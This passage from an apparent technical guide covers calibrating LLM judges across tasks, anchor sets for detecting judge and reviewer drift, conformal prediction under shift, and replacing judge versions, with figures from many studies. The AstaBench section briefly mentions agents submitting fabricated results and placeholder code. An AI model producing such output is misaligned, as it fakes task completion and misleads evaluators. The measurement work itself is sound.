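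Results for the stronger judges are more relevant to a team that uses a current model. The four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started from a better Brier score, 0.299. Source-fitted Platt scaling worsened it by 0.018 on average and did harm in 55% of transfers, while Platt scaling with 16 target labels improved it by 0.118. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which started at 0.232, the source-fitted map worsened the score by 0.052, while the target-fitted map improved it by 0.052 and did no harm on any task. When the raw scores are good, a source-fitted map seems to have less error to correct, so the error it brings from the old task matters more. But the Claude result comes from one judge on eight tasks, and Afrin and Shihab call the trend suggestive.

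The 448 transfers also provide less evidence than their number suggests. A map fitted on the target task is the same whatever the source, so the transfers contain only 64 distinct results for it, one per judge and task. The 9% harm rate for target-fitted temperature scaling is six of those 64, with a 95% interval from 0 to 24%. The interval for source-fitted temperature scaling is 2 to 26%, so the study does not establish which method does harm less often. Target-fitted temperature scaling did have the best or equal-best average Brier score under all ten ways the researchers split the labels.

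A better Brier score did not guarantee better decisions. Afrin and Shihab simulated a rule that accepts an answer if its probability is at least 0.5 and incurs a fixed penalty for each answer it sets aside. A Platt map fitted on the seven other tasks cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728. A team that acts on individual scores has to test both the probabilities and its acceptance rule on the new task.

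This study used no human labels. Unit tests checked the code and fixed rules checked most other answers, but the labels for summaries are weak. A summary counted as correct if it shared enough wording with a reference summary, and a small Qwen model decided the borderline cases, which were 65% of the total. When the researchers replaced that model's decisions with a strict wording threshold, only 32.5% of the labels stayed the same. The results for summaries therefore provide little evidence about what human readers would accept.

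### The accuracy gap as a warning sign

A team might expect a calibration map to fail when the new task is much harder or easier than the old one. The *accuracy gap* between the tasks is $|\pi_t - \pi_s|$, where $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$ are the shares of correct answers on the old (source) and new (target) tasks. Estimating it requires labels from the new task.

A large gap can prove that a map is wrong, as Afrin and Shihab show. Let $\mu$ be the average probability that the map gives on a task. The map's calibration error, $\text{CE}$, is the average distance between its probabilities and the actual frequencies. It is at least as large as the distance between the two averages, because opposite errors cancel in an average but not in a sum of distances:

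$$\text{CE}_t \geq |\pi_t - \mu_t|.$$

The right side is the size of the average residual. It splits into three parts:

$$\pi_t - \mu_t = (\pi_t - \pi_s) + (\pi_s - \mu_s) + (\mu_s - \mu_t).$$

The second and third parts can offset the first by no more than their own size, so

$$\text{CE}_t \geq |\pi_t - \pi_s| - |\pi_s - \mu_s| - |\mu_t - \mu_s|.$$

Suppose the tutor gets 80% of mathematics answers and 50% of coding answers right, while the map's probabilities average 0.80 on mathematics and 0.70 on code. The accuracy gap is 0.30, but the map's average output fell by only 0.10. Since the map has no average error on mathematics, its calibration error on code is at least 0.20. If the judge had detected that the code was worse and the map's average had fallen to 0.50, the bound would be zero and the gap would not show any calibration error.

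A small gap is no reassurance. In the earlier example with scores of 0.25 and 0.75, half the answers were correct for the old system and for both new ones, so both accuracy gaps were zero. The calibration error was also zero for the system whose scores kept their meaning, but for the one whose scores reversed it, the error was

$$\tfrac12\,|0.75 - 0.25| + \tfrac12\,|0.25 - 0.75| = 0.5.$$

In the experiment, the gap was a poor predictor of harm. Its correlation with the change in Brier score under source-fitted Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. A positive value means that larger gaps went with less improvement. The correlation fell to 0.09 on the second model's answers. The researchers computed the gap without the labels used to test the map. Including those labels would have inflated the first correlation to 0.44.

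The study may understate the association, because 16 labels per task give only a rough estimate of the gap, with a standard error of up to 18 points. But a team with few labels faces the same noise. The raw scores' Brier score on the 16 target labels was a better guide, and it predicted the error that remained after calibration for both models' answers.

### A certificate that rarely rejects

Afrin and Shihab turned the bound into a certificate, a rule that rejects a map only when the labels show, with a chosen level of confidence, that its calibration error exceeds a tolerance. The bound uses true averages, which the team can only estimate, so the certificate subtracts an allowance for sampling error. With hats for estimates, it computes

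$$L = |\hat\pi_t - \hat\pi_s| - |\hat\mu_t - \hat\mu_s| - |\hat\pi_s - \hat\mu_s| - 4\epsilon_s - 2\epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(4(K+1)/\delta\big)}{2n}},$$

and rejects the map if $L$ is above the tolerance. Here $n$ is the number of labels on a task, $K$ is the number of maps under test, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a false result. The allowance comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true one, whatever the distribution of the data.

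With six maps, a 5% chance of error and 16 labels per task, $\epsilon$ is 0.44 and the total allowance is 2.67. No accuracy gap can exceed 1, so the certificate could not have rejected any map in the real transfers. In simulations built from the real scores, nearly every map had a calibration error above the tolerance of 0.10. The certificate rejected none of these maps with up to 256 labels per task, 2% with 512 and 13% with 1,024. At 1,024 labels the allowance is still 0.33, so the gap must exceed the other two terms by 0.43 before the certificate rejects a map.

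Much of this weakness comes from measuring the error through the source task. Once the team has target labels, it can use the first inequality directly and compute $|\hat\pi_t - \hat\mu_t| - 2\epsilon_t$. The same proof covers this version, and the allowance at 1,024 labels falls from 0.33 to 0.11. An ordinary transport test can detect smaller biases still because it uses the observed spread of the residuals. If their standard deviation is 0.45, the test has an 80% chance of showing that a bias of 0.14 exceeds the 0.10 tolerance with the same 1,024 labels. Its p-values are approximate, whereas the certificate's guarantee holds exactly for any sample size, but few teams need an exact guarantee enough to justify the extra labels.

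With only 16 labels, neither method is much use. The transport test would miss a bias as large as 0.32 one time in five. Afrin and Shihab recommend using such a small sample to fit a temperature for the new task rather than to test the old map.

### Why reweighting had no effect between real tasks

Importance weighting corrected the constructed shifts described earlier but made no difference on the real transfers, where the average Brier score was 0.362 with and without weights. It worked on the constructed shifts because of how the researchers built them.

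The researchers kept a judge's real scores but made up the labels so that answers below the median score were correct 75% of the time and answers above it 25% of the time. Platt scaling could not fit this pattern because they did not allow it to give a higher score a lower probability. They then drew a source sample with mostly high scores and a target sample with mostly low scores. An unweighted map mainly fitted the high scores and was wrong about most of the target. But every score in the target sample could also occur in the source sample, so the weights had relevant cases to emphasise.

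No such cases existed between real tasks. The researchers computed the weights from the words in each question, and the tasks shared too few words. After they capped the largest weights, nearly all the weights were equal, so the weighted map was almost the same as the unweighted one.

Correcting for label shift worked less well than making no correction. The method estimates the new task's pass rate from unlabelled scores and adjusts the map to match. It had helped with the constructed label shift, but on real transfers it raised the Brier score by 0.023 and did harm in 49% of cases, or 59% with the second model's answers. The judges evidently scored correct summaries differently from correct arithmetic answers.

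A team could create overlap by describing cases more coarsely, for example by weighting by the judge's score alone. Every mathematics answer scored 0.8 would then match every piece of code scored 0.8. But the weights would be valid only if a score of 0.8 meant the same thing on both tasks, which is what the team set out to check.

### Prediction intervals across tasks

Some researchers replace the single corrected score with a range that should contain the reference label. *Conformal prediction* builds the range from past errors. Suppose a team has 99 answers with scores and labels between 0 and 1, and measures the distance between each score and its label. If the 90th smallest distance is 0.2, a new answer with a score of 0.7 gets the range 0.5 to 0.9. Such ranges contain the label at least 90% of the time if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does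 not depend on their order. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to judges' ratings under that condition in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*.

A new task breaks the condition. Weighted conformal prediction tries to restore it by giving more weight to past errors on cases that resemble the new ones, but it has the same problem when too few past cases do. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) measures resemblance with embeddings, lists of numbers that place prompts with similar meanings close together. It notes that when the tasks are far apart, the weights can become very uneven and the ranges too wide to be useful.

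Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, describe each case by a few features that explain the judge's errors, and compute the weights from those features instead of the full text. They call the method RoWCI. Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, give a worked version. A judge marks each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on five points:

- whether the judge could verify the answer;
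- whether the reasoning supports it;
- whether it meets the stated requirements;
- how many of seven other answers to the same question agree with it;
- whether it has more support than any rival answer.

There are at most 243 possible combinations of marks, so a mathematics answer and a law answer can easily receive the same combination. A small model fitted on labelled answers predicts the label from the marks. The model's past errors, weighted by how common each combination is on the new task, determine the width of the range.

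The ranges are right only if a given combination of marks implies the same chance of being correct on both tasks. This assumption is more plausible for a combination of marks than for a single score, because if the judge has checked an answer's reasoning and found it consistent, that is probably good evidence that the answer is correct in more than one subject. The assumption could still fail between mathematics and law if the judge checks sums reliably but legal claims badly.

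Noh and colleagues report that their ranges came closer to the intended coverage than other methods' did when the evaluated model, the way of responding or the topic changed. A change of topic is milder than a change from mathematics to summaries. *Range-GRPO* used ranges calibrated on mathematics answers to train a model on unlabelled questions from other subjects. The model averaged 56.6% on three benchmarks outside mathematics, against 52.9% for the best competing method that used the same labels. This is indirect evidence that the calibration transferred, since a range can be a useful training signal even if it contains the true label less often than it should.

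*CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026), a companion to the 1,176-transfer study, gives direct measurements across tasks. Its method sorts questions into three groups by their wording and estimates how common each group is in the old and new data. It then labels each answer "correct", "incorrect" or both. Because the group shares are uncertain, it includes every label that would qualify under any plausible set of shares. The table shows the results on 336 transfers between seven tasks, with a target of 90%.

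| Method | Outputs that contain the true label | Average number of labels | Transfers below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted conformal prediction | 88.2% | 1.61 | 128 |
| CS-WCP | 96.2% | 1.87 | 48 |
| Simple group weights, stricter setting | 97.0% | 1.89 | 38 |

CS-WCP reached its higher coverage mostly by returning both labels. It averaged 1.87 labels per answer, so it gave a single verdict on about 13% of answers, compared with about 39% for the unweighted method. The averages imply that roughly 30% of the single verdicts were wrong under either method. A rule that ignored the judge, picked one label at random for 7.6% of answers and returned both labels for the rest would also cover 96.2%, with an average of 1.92 labels. For the tutoring company, such output would send almost every summary to a person, which is safer than trusting the mathematics map but saves little work.

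### A voice agent in two industries

A change of industry can have the same effect as a change of task. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human reviewers on 120 retail and 122 telecoms customer-service conversations. They suggest correcting each metric with a separate linear equation, human score ≈ $\alpha$ × judge score + $\beta$. They consider this reasonable for retail but doubtful for telecoms, where it may not close the gap between judge and human scores.

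The argument rests on correlations between the human and judge averages across ten metrics, not on fitted lines. In retail the correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5, and in telecoms it was 0.30 and 0.59. But one metric, the number of turns an agent needs to recover from an error, averages 2.5 in retail while the other nine lie between 0 and 1, so it dominates the correlation. Rank correlation, which limits the influence of one extreme value, was nearly the same in both settings for GPT-5, at 0.54 in retail and 0.50 in telecoms. A high correlation across metrics also doesn't show that a line fits the conversations within any one metric.

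The published averages allow a more direct check. For each metric, the table shows GPT-5's telecoms score multiplied by the ratio of human to GPT-5 scores in retail. A team with labels only from retail might make this adjustment.

| Metric | GPT-5, telecoms | After the retail correction | Human reviewers, telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| User experience | 0.429 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| Turn efficiency | 0.985 | 0.821 | 0.875 |
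| Accuracy of critical fields | 0.485 | 0.519 | 0.839 |
| Safety recall | 0.204 | 0.302 | 0.860 |
| Safety of irreversible actions | 0.186 | 0.298 | 0.993 |

The correction carries over almost perfectly for user experience and fairly well for turn efficiency, but it fails badly on both safety metrics. A team using it would report that the telecoms agent handled irreversible actions safely about 30% of the time, while the reviewers' score was 99%. A team therefore has to check each metric separately before reusing a correction, because success on one metric doesn't show that the correction will work on another.

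Singh and colleagues trace the safety gap to conversations where the agent should hand the customer to a person, for instance to unlock a SIM card. The judges sometimes credited the agent for handing over a risky request and sometimes penalised it for leaving the task unfinished. Rescaling cannot fix this, because the same correct action receives both high and low scores. The team would have to rewrite the criterion to specify when a handover is right, then label telecoms conversations under the new wording.

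## Choosing human-labelled anchor items and keeping them valid

A judge can change while the chatbot, customers and reviewers stay the same, for example when the judge's provider updates the model. To detect this, a team can keep an *anchor set* of fixed answers with fixed human labels and have the current judge rescore the answers at intervals. The chatbot team might set aside 100 old answers, half of which people accepted. If the judge passes 55 of them in January and 70 in March, it has probably changed, because random variation between runs rarely makes so large a difference.

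### What an anchor set can detect

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) shows that a new chatbot or new kinds of question cannot affect this check, because the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels depends only on the anchors and the current judge. For the same reason, the check can't replace fresh labels. When the chatbot began to write longer answers, for example, the judge would have scored the old anchors the same as before. The team therefore needs anchors to check the judge and a labelled random sample of current answers to check the calibration map.

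A judge can also change without changing the average gap. Suppose it first passes 40 of the 50 good anchors and 15 of the 50 bad ones, and after an update it passes 35 good and 20 bad ones. It passes 55 anchors both times, but sensitivity has fallen from 0.8 to 0.7, specificity from 0.7 to 0.6, and Youden's J from 0.5 to 0.3. The team should therefore track the judge's results on good and bad anchors separately, which is the main use of the human labels here. Comparing the judge's new scores with its old ones would reveal a change, but not whether the judge had become less accurate.

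### Which answers to include

An answer that every version of the judge passes is little help in detecting a small change. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect in benchmarks that rank models by asking a judge to compare each model's answers with those of one baseline model. The paper uses "anchor" for that baseline model, not for a labelled answer. The researchers tried 22 models as the baseline, on 750 prompts and with five judges, and compared the resulting rankings with those from all pairs of models, which took 866,250 comparisons.

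Middle-ranked baselines worked best. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation with the all-pairs ranking (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders) was 0.96 when Gemma 3 27B was the baseline and 0.82 when the baseline was o3, the strongest model. The o3 model beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared. The choice of baseline changed the correlation with human rankings by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, and switching judges changed it by 0.18.

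*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps test questions that at least one reference model passes 20 to 80% of the time. By analogy, many anchors should have scores near the team's threshold for releasing an answer, since a small change in the judge will alter release decisions there first.

The set still needs answers from the whole score range. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues) represented each of several large benchmarks with 100 anchor questions and used them to predict models' full results. Questions that covered the range of difficulty gave better predictions than the questions that best separated strong models from weak ones. But with 100 questions, random sampling was nearly as good. On one suite, its rank correlation with the full results was 0.91, against 0.94 for the careful selection, and on the other, both reached 0.98. The careful selection also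 needed results from dozens of reference models, whereas a chatbot team usually has one judge, so a random sample within a few score ranges is a reasonable substitute.

The team should also sample separately from each kind of answer the judge might treat differently, such as long answers, refund questions or answers in Spanish. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) lists three designs that exam boards use: equal numbers from each score category, numbers in proportion to the original scores, or a mixture. Equal numbers provide enough cases of rare scores, but the average then needs weights that match the mix of scores in current answers. Suppose 10% of current answers get low scores but half the anchors do, and the judge starts scoring only the low-scoring answers 0.10 higher. The unweighted average over the anchors rises by 0.05, while the average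 over current answers rises by 0.01.

Answers from real traffic are safer anchors than answers the team writes or picks to illustrate a point. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of several judges on machine-learning research proposals. Its 48 anchors included 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 chosen without regard to quality. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on 220 other proposals, so the anchors overstated the change. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 the anchors understated it, showing a shift of 0.45 compared with 0.73 on a larger pool.

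Zhang and Yang put the minimum at about 24 stratified anchors for a judge that works normally. According to the power formula for the transport test, a team with 24 anchors can detect an average change of about 0.09 if the changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. With 100 anchors, the team can detect a change of 0.04.

Anchors should also stay out of the judge's training data. Zhang and Yang's proposals came from conference submissions, and the newer Qwen judge could identify 29% of them by title, compared with 12% for the older one. The two versions' scores differed more on proposals that a judge recognised. However, these proposals were also older and better, and a test with disguised titles was inconclusive, so the effect of recognition on scores is uncertain. With little effort, a team can take anchors from private conversations, remove personal details, and use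 a provider that agrees not to train on them. It should not use anchors as examples in the judge's prompt or to choose between prompts, because the judge will then look better on them than on other answers.

### How exam boards link scores across years

Exam boards have a similar problem when average marks rise from one year to the next, because the candidates may have been better or the questions easier. *Common-item equating* separates the two explanations by using some of the same questions in both years.

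Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, describe how the Duolingo English Test does this across quarterly periods. A statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability on the same scale, but each quarter's scale has its own zero and unit. A straight line converts one to the other:

$$\text{old scale} = A \times \text{new scale} + B.$$

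A simple version of the method chooses $A$ and $B$ so that the common questions have the same mean and spread in both periods:

$$A = \frac{\text{SD}_{\text{old}}}{\text{SD}_{\text{new}}}, \qquad B = \text{mean}_{\text{old}} - A \times \text{mean}_{\text{new}}.$$

In this invented example, someone has posted question 5 online between the two years.

| Common question | Difficulty, last year | Difficulty, this year |
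|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.1 | −2.0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 (leaked) | 2.1 | 0.0 |

With all five questions, $A$ is 1.11 and $B$ is 0.94. If each year's average candidate is at zero on that year's scale, this year's average candidate appears to be 0.94 units better than last year's. But question 5, which leaked, is 1.16 units from the line, further than any other. Without it, the line fits the other four exactly, with $A$ at 0.8 and $B$ at 0.5, so including the leaked question nearly doubled the apparent improvement.

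To screen for such questions, Jewsbury and colleagues fit a provisional line, then remove the tenth of the questions that fit it worst and refit, up to five times. They then use a more robust method for the final link. Across four quarters, the linked difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data.

An evaluation team can use the same arithmetic to convert a judge's new scores to its old scale, with the anchors as common items. The anchors' scores must be well spread out because the slope of the conversion depends on them. When Zhang and Yang fitted a line between the two Gemma versions, the older judge's scores for the anchors fell within a two-point range. The fitted slope was 2.5, and the line did much worse than no correction on other proposals, though the narrow range was only part of the reason.

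Automatically removing anchors that fit badly is riskier for judges than for exams. An anchor may fit badly because its label is out of date, for instance if the answer promises refunds within 30 days and the company now allows 14. But if an update has made the judge more lenient on refund questions, the refund anchors will also be the ones that fit worst, and removing them would hide the change. The team should ask people to relabel the badly fitting anchors and remove only those whose labels no longer hold.

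### When the human standard moves

If reviewers gradually become stricter, the judge still agrees with the old anchor labels as often as before. But the residuals on fresh labels turn negative, and the team may wrongly blame the chatbot or the map.

Human reviewers disagree with one another. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, analysed ratings that 15 trained reviewers gave to news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models. On summaries that at least two people had rated, weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Reviewers agreed exactly on accuracy 68.5% of the time, but kappa was low partly because they gave the top grade so often, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

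To separate the quality of a summary from the strictness of its reviewer, the researchers used a model of the odds of receiving grade $k$ instead of the grade below:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \rho - \tau_k.$$

Here $\theta$ is the quality of the summary, $\delta$ the difficulty of the criterion, $\rho$ the reviewer's severity and $\tau_k$ the reviewer's threshold for that grade. One extra unit of severity multiplies the odds of the higher grade by $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. T5 had the highest raw average among the language models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above it and above the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept. They fitted a separate statistical model for each source, so the adjusted scores may not share a scale.

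They recommend three to five reviewers per item, with enough overlap to compare the reviewers. If each reviewer independently gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of five about 6%. The expense of extra reviewers is easier to justify for anchors than for other answers, because the team uses anchor labels for months.

The same annotator may also label an item differently the second time. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, two annotators each labelled 80 hidden repeats. One kept 61 of their original labels and the other kept 67. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for one group of items also rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days. The hidden repeats could not confirm this shift, because only two of that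 annotator's labels changed to "annoying" and none changed from it.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two ratings agreed moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. The average rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01. Between rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned a model to the first ratings and used it to select new ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the gain disappeared after subtracting the change in the repeated idea's score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that human standards drift, but their data are clearer evidence that individual ratings are noisy, since the interval for the average change includes zero. They suggest that seeing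 more AI-generated ideas may have changed what people compared the repeated idea with, but they did not test this separately.

Exam boards check for such changes by giving current markers old scripts, which is called *trend scoring*. In 2020, markers for NAEP, the US national school assessment, rescored reading answers that nine-year-olds had written in 2012. NAEP supervisors also review about 5% of each marker's current work. These checks can keep standards fairly stable. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that markers of English essays became stricter on some traits and more lenient on others, with a total effect of less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. People who review chatbot answers may drift more, because many are temporary workers with less training.

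A chatbot team can do the same by hiding old anchors among the new answers that reviewers label. If a fifth of verdicts change at random, 80 repeats are enough to detect a 14-point shift in the acceptance rate, but detecting a 5-point shift takes about 630. The team should therefore combine results from several rounds before concluding that the standard is stable.

If the company deliberately changes the guidelines, the old labels on affected anchors are wrong. The team should relabel those anchors, recompute the judge's baseline and record which version of the guidelines each label follows. Otherwise, a judge that correctly follows the new guidelines will seem to have become less accurate.

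### Using a stronger model as the reference

Labels from a strong model are much cheaper than human labels. In Li's experiments, a call to the strong judge cost about $0.0016, so 1,000 labels would cost less than $2. But the strong model may share the judge's errors, as GPT-5 may have done in the Arena study. If people accept 60% of the answers, the strong model accepts 68%, and the map predicts 70%, then the average residual is −0.02 against the model's labels and −0.10 against human labels, so a transport test using the model's labels would probably pass a map that is ten points too high.

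*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a chain of models evaluating one another can become more consistent while moving away from human judgement, for example by favouring fluency over accuracy. The provider can also update the strong model without notice, which changes the reference and makes every map fitted to it suspect.

A team can limit these risks with prediction-powered inference, with the strong model as the judge and people labelling a random subset of the answers. The estimate gains more precision when the model agrees more closely with people. With 100 human labels alone, the margin of error on a pass rate near 60% is about ±0.10. Adding 1,000 model labels reduces it to about ±0.08 if the model and people disagree on 16% of answers, and to ±0.05 if they disagree on 4%. Anchors need human labels in any case, because the team uses them to check models.

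### Replacing old anchors

Anchors become less useful as the chatbot improves and customers ask about new products. Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that the best baseline model changes as the models being compared improve, and the best anchors probably change too. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) adds that repeated questions can become too easy or too familiar, so a test has to renew its content while keeping some items the same to link the results.

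1. Draw candidates at random from recent answers within each score range and kind of question, and record each answer's chance of selection.
2. Have several reviewers label the candidates, with old anchors hidden among them to check the human standard.
3. Score both sets with the same judge, in the same period, and record the average gap between its scores and the labels for each set.
4. Keep scoring both sets for an overlap period. If the gap changes on one set but not the other, find out which kinds of answer are responsible.
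5. Retire the old anchors in batches, but keep a core of long-lived ones.

The overlap lets the team add up changes across the two sets. Suppose the judge's scores on the old set exceed the human labels by an average of 0.05 in January and 0.06 in March. On the new set, the excess is 0.08 in March and 0.12 in June. The total change is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A team that retired the old set before scoring the new one would have to compare June's 0.12 with January's 0.05 and would report a change of 0.07. The extra 0.02 comes from the switch to new answers, because the judge's excess in March was already 0.02 higher on the new set than on the old one.

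This calculation assumes that a change in the judge affects both sets equally, and small errors can accumulate over many replacements. Habba and colleagues found that their prediction error stayed low as they added benchmarks one at a time while keeping the old anchors' difficulties fixed, but test questions have stable correct answers. A chatbot team can check for accumulated error by scoring the core anchors again and comparing the total change since January with the sum of the changes measured at each step. The team should also avoid replacing anchors in the same month as the judge or the guidelines, because that would leave no stable point of comparison.

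## Replacing the judge with a newer version

Teams often replace a judge because a better model is available or because the provider is withdrawing the old one. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) describes a typical case. Providers had deprecated the models that scored two tasks in AstaBench, Ai2's benchmark of scientific research tasks, so the institute switched to newer versions from the same model families. Scores stayed comparable on one task, but on the other the new judge was notably stricter because it penalised fabricated results and placeholder code more reliably. Ai2 rescored the agents on its leaderboard. Otherwise, an agent tested after the switch would have looked worse than an equally good one tested before it.

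An upgrade breaks a calibration map in the same way. Suppose the chatbot team's new judge scores every answer 0.1 higher than the old one did. Answers that used to score 0.8 now score 0.9, and people still accept 70% of them. If the old map converts a score of 0.9 to an acceptance rate of 82%, the team will report a 12-point improvement in answers that haven't changed.

The human labels are still valid because they describe the answers, not the judge. The team can run the new judge on its 500 labelled answers and fit a new map without paying reviewers. If the chatbot has changed since people labelled those answers, the team still needs a transport test. The old scores are harder to repair, and the right repair depends on how the judge changed.

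### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang model the score that judge version $v$ gives to an item $x$ as

$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v \cdot z(x) + b_v\big).$$

Here $z(x)$ is a list of assessments of the item, such as its soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights $w_v$ set how much each assessment counts, $b_v$ is a constant, and $g_v$ is an increasing function that turns the total into a score. An upgrade can change the constant, the weights or the function. The table shows how each change might affect the scores of five invented answers.

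| Answer | Old judge | New judge: origin moved | New judge: order changed | New judge: resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| E | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Average | 5.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

If only the constant changes, the *origin* of the scale moves. Every answer here gains one point, so adding one to the old scores gives the new scores exactly. A monotone map, which never reverses the order of two scores, can correct for this change.

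Changing the weights can also change the order of the answers. Suppose one answer scores 8 for evidence and 4 for novelty, and another scores 5 and 8. A judge that weights evidence at 0.7 and novelty at 0.3 ranks the first higher, by 6.8 to 5.9. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it ranks the second higher, by 6.8 to 5.6. No monotone map from the old scores to the new ones can reproduce this reversal. For the five answers in the table, isotonic regression of the new scores on the old ones predicts 3.5 for A and B and 6.3 for the rest. These predictions have the right average, but the one for C is 1.7 points too low.

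If the function becomes almost flat, the judge loses *resolution* and gives nearly everything the same score. A map from the old scores to the new ones discards the differences between A, B, C and D, which cannot be recovered from the new scores.

The averages don't distinguish the three cases. The average rises by one point when the origin moves or when the judge stops telling answers apart, and it stays the same when the order changes.

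### Three upgrades and 348 research proposals

Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They used three pairs of open-weight models because they could freeze the files, which prevented providers from altering a judge during the study. The models scored 348 machine-learning research proposals from an existing collection, which were derived from conference submissions and came with human reviewers' ratings of soundness. Before each stage, the researchers fixed their prompts and analysis plans in writing. In the table, *separation* is the difference between the average scores of sound and flawed anchors, in standard deviations.

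| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average score, in standard deviations (positive = more lenient) | +0.33 | −0.11 | +0.45 |
| 95% interval | +0.24 to +0.43 | −0.26 to +0.03 | +0.29 to +0.62 |
| Separation of sound and flawed anchors | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |

Qwen became more lenient by about the same amount on the anchors and on the other proposals, so Zhang and Yang classify this shift as mainly a change of origin.

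Mistral's average also rose, but the average means little because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different justification for each proposal, and when the researchers asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones, so the failure was in converting its assessments into scores. Changing the sampling temperature made no difference, but rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores. The same version gave a normal range of scores on 48 code-review items. A team that sees scores collapse like this should try a new prompt before rejecting the model.

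Gemma's average score shifted little because large movements in opposite directions mostly offset each other. The new version scored the weakest third of proposals, as rated by the human reviewers, 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old one did, the middle third 0.20 higher, and the strongest third 0.43 higher. Zhang and Yang treat this reversal as a sign that the new version ranks the proposals in a different order. The reversal doesn't prove this by itself, since a judge that kept the same order but used more of the scale would also lower the weak proposals and raise the strong ones. The rank correlations below and the failure of every map Zhang and Yang tried are better evidence.

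A newer judge that ranks items differently can be ranking them better. Of the six judges, the new Gemma agreed best with the reviewers' soundness ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. Its scores don't continue the old Gemma's well, but they may be the best ones to calibrate against human labels.

### How much of the change is noise?

If a team used these judges to pick the best 30% of proposals, upgrading Qwen would have replaced 37% of the selected proposals, upgrading Gemma 39%, and upgrading Mistral 59%. Picking a new 30% at random would replace about 70%.

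But a judge can also pick different proposals when it scores the same pool twice, because its output is partly random. Zhang and Yang therefore ran every judge a second time. The table also gives the rank correlation between two runs (Kendall's τ).

| | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection replaced: old judge run twice | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Selection replaced: new judge run twice | 29% | 11% | 3% |
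| Selection replaced: old judge against new | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| τ, old judge run twice | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| τ, new judge run twice | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| τ, old judge against new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Most of Qwen's turnover would have happened even without an upgrade. The new Mistral, with 3% turnover, looks stable only because a fixed rule broke the ties among its many identical scores.

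Zhang and Yang attribute 12 points of turnover to the change of version for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Those figures imply total turnover of 38%, 52% and 34%, but the totals for Gemma and Mistral don't match the headline numbers. The rank correlations are more consistent. In all three families, the two versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself, though the difference is small for Qwen.

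### Why shared facts and global maps did not help

Two versions might disagree because one knows more about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions the same short list of facts from each proposal. On 128 proposals scored with Qwen and Gemma, this narrowed the gap between their scores by only 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.16. Lists of general facts that contained no information about the proposal narrowed it by 0.17 for Qwen and 0.11 for Gemma. The small effect therefore seems to come from adding a list to the prompt, whatever the list contains.

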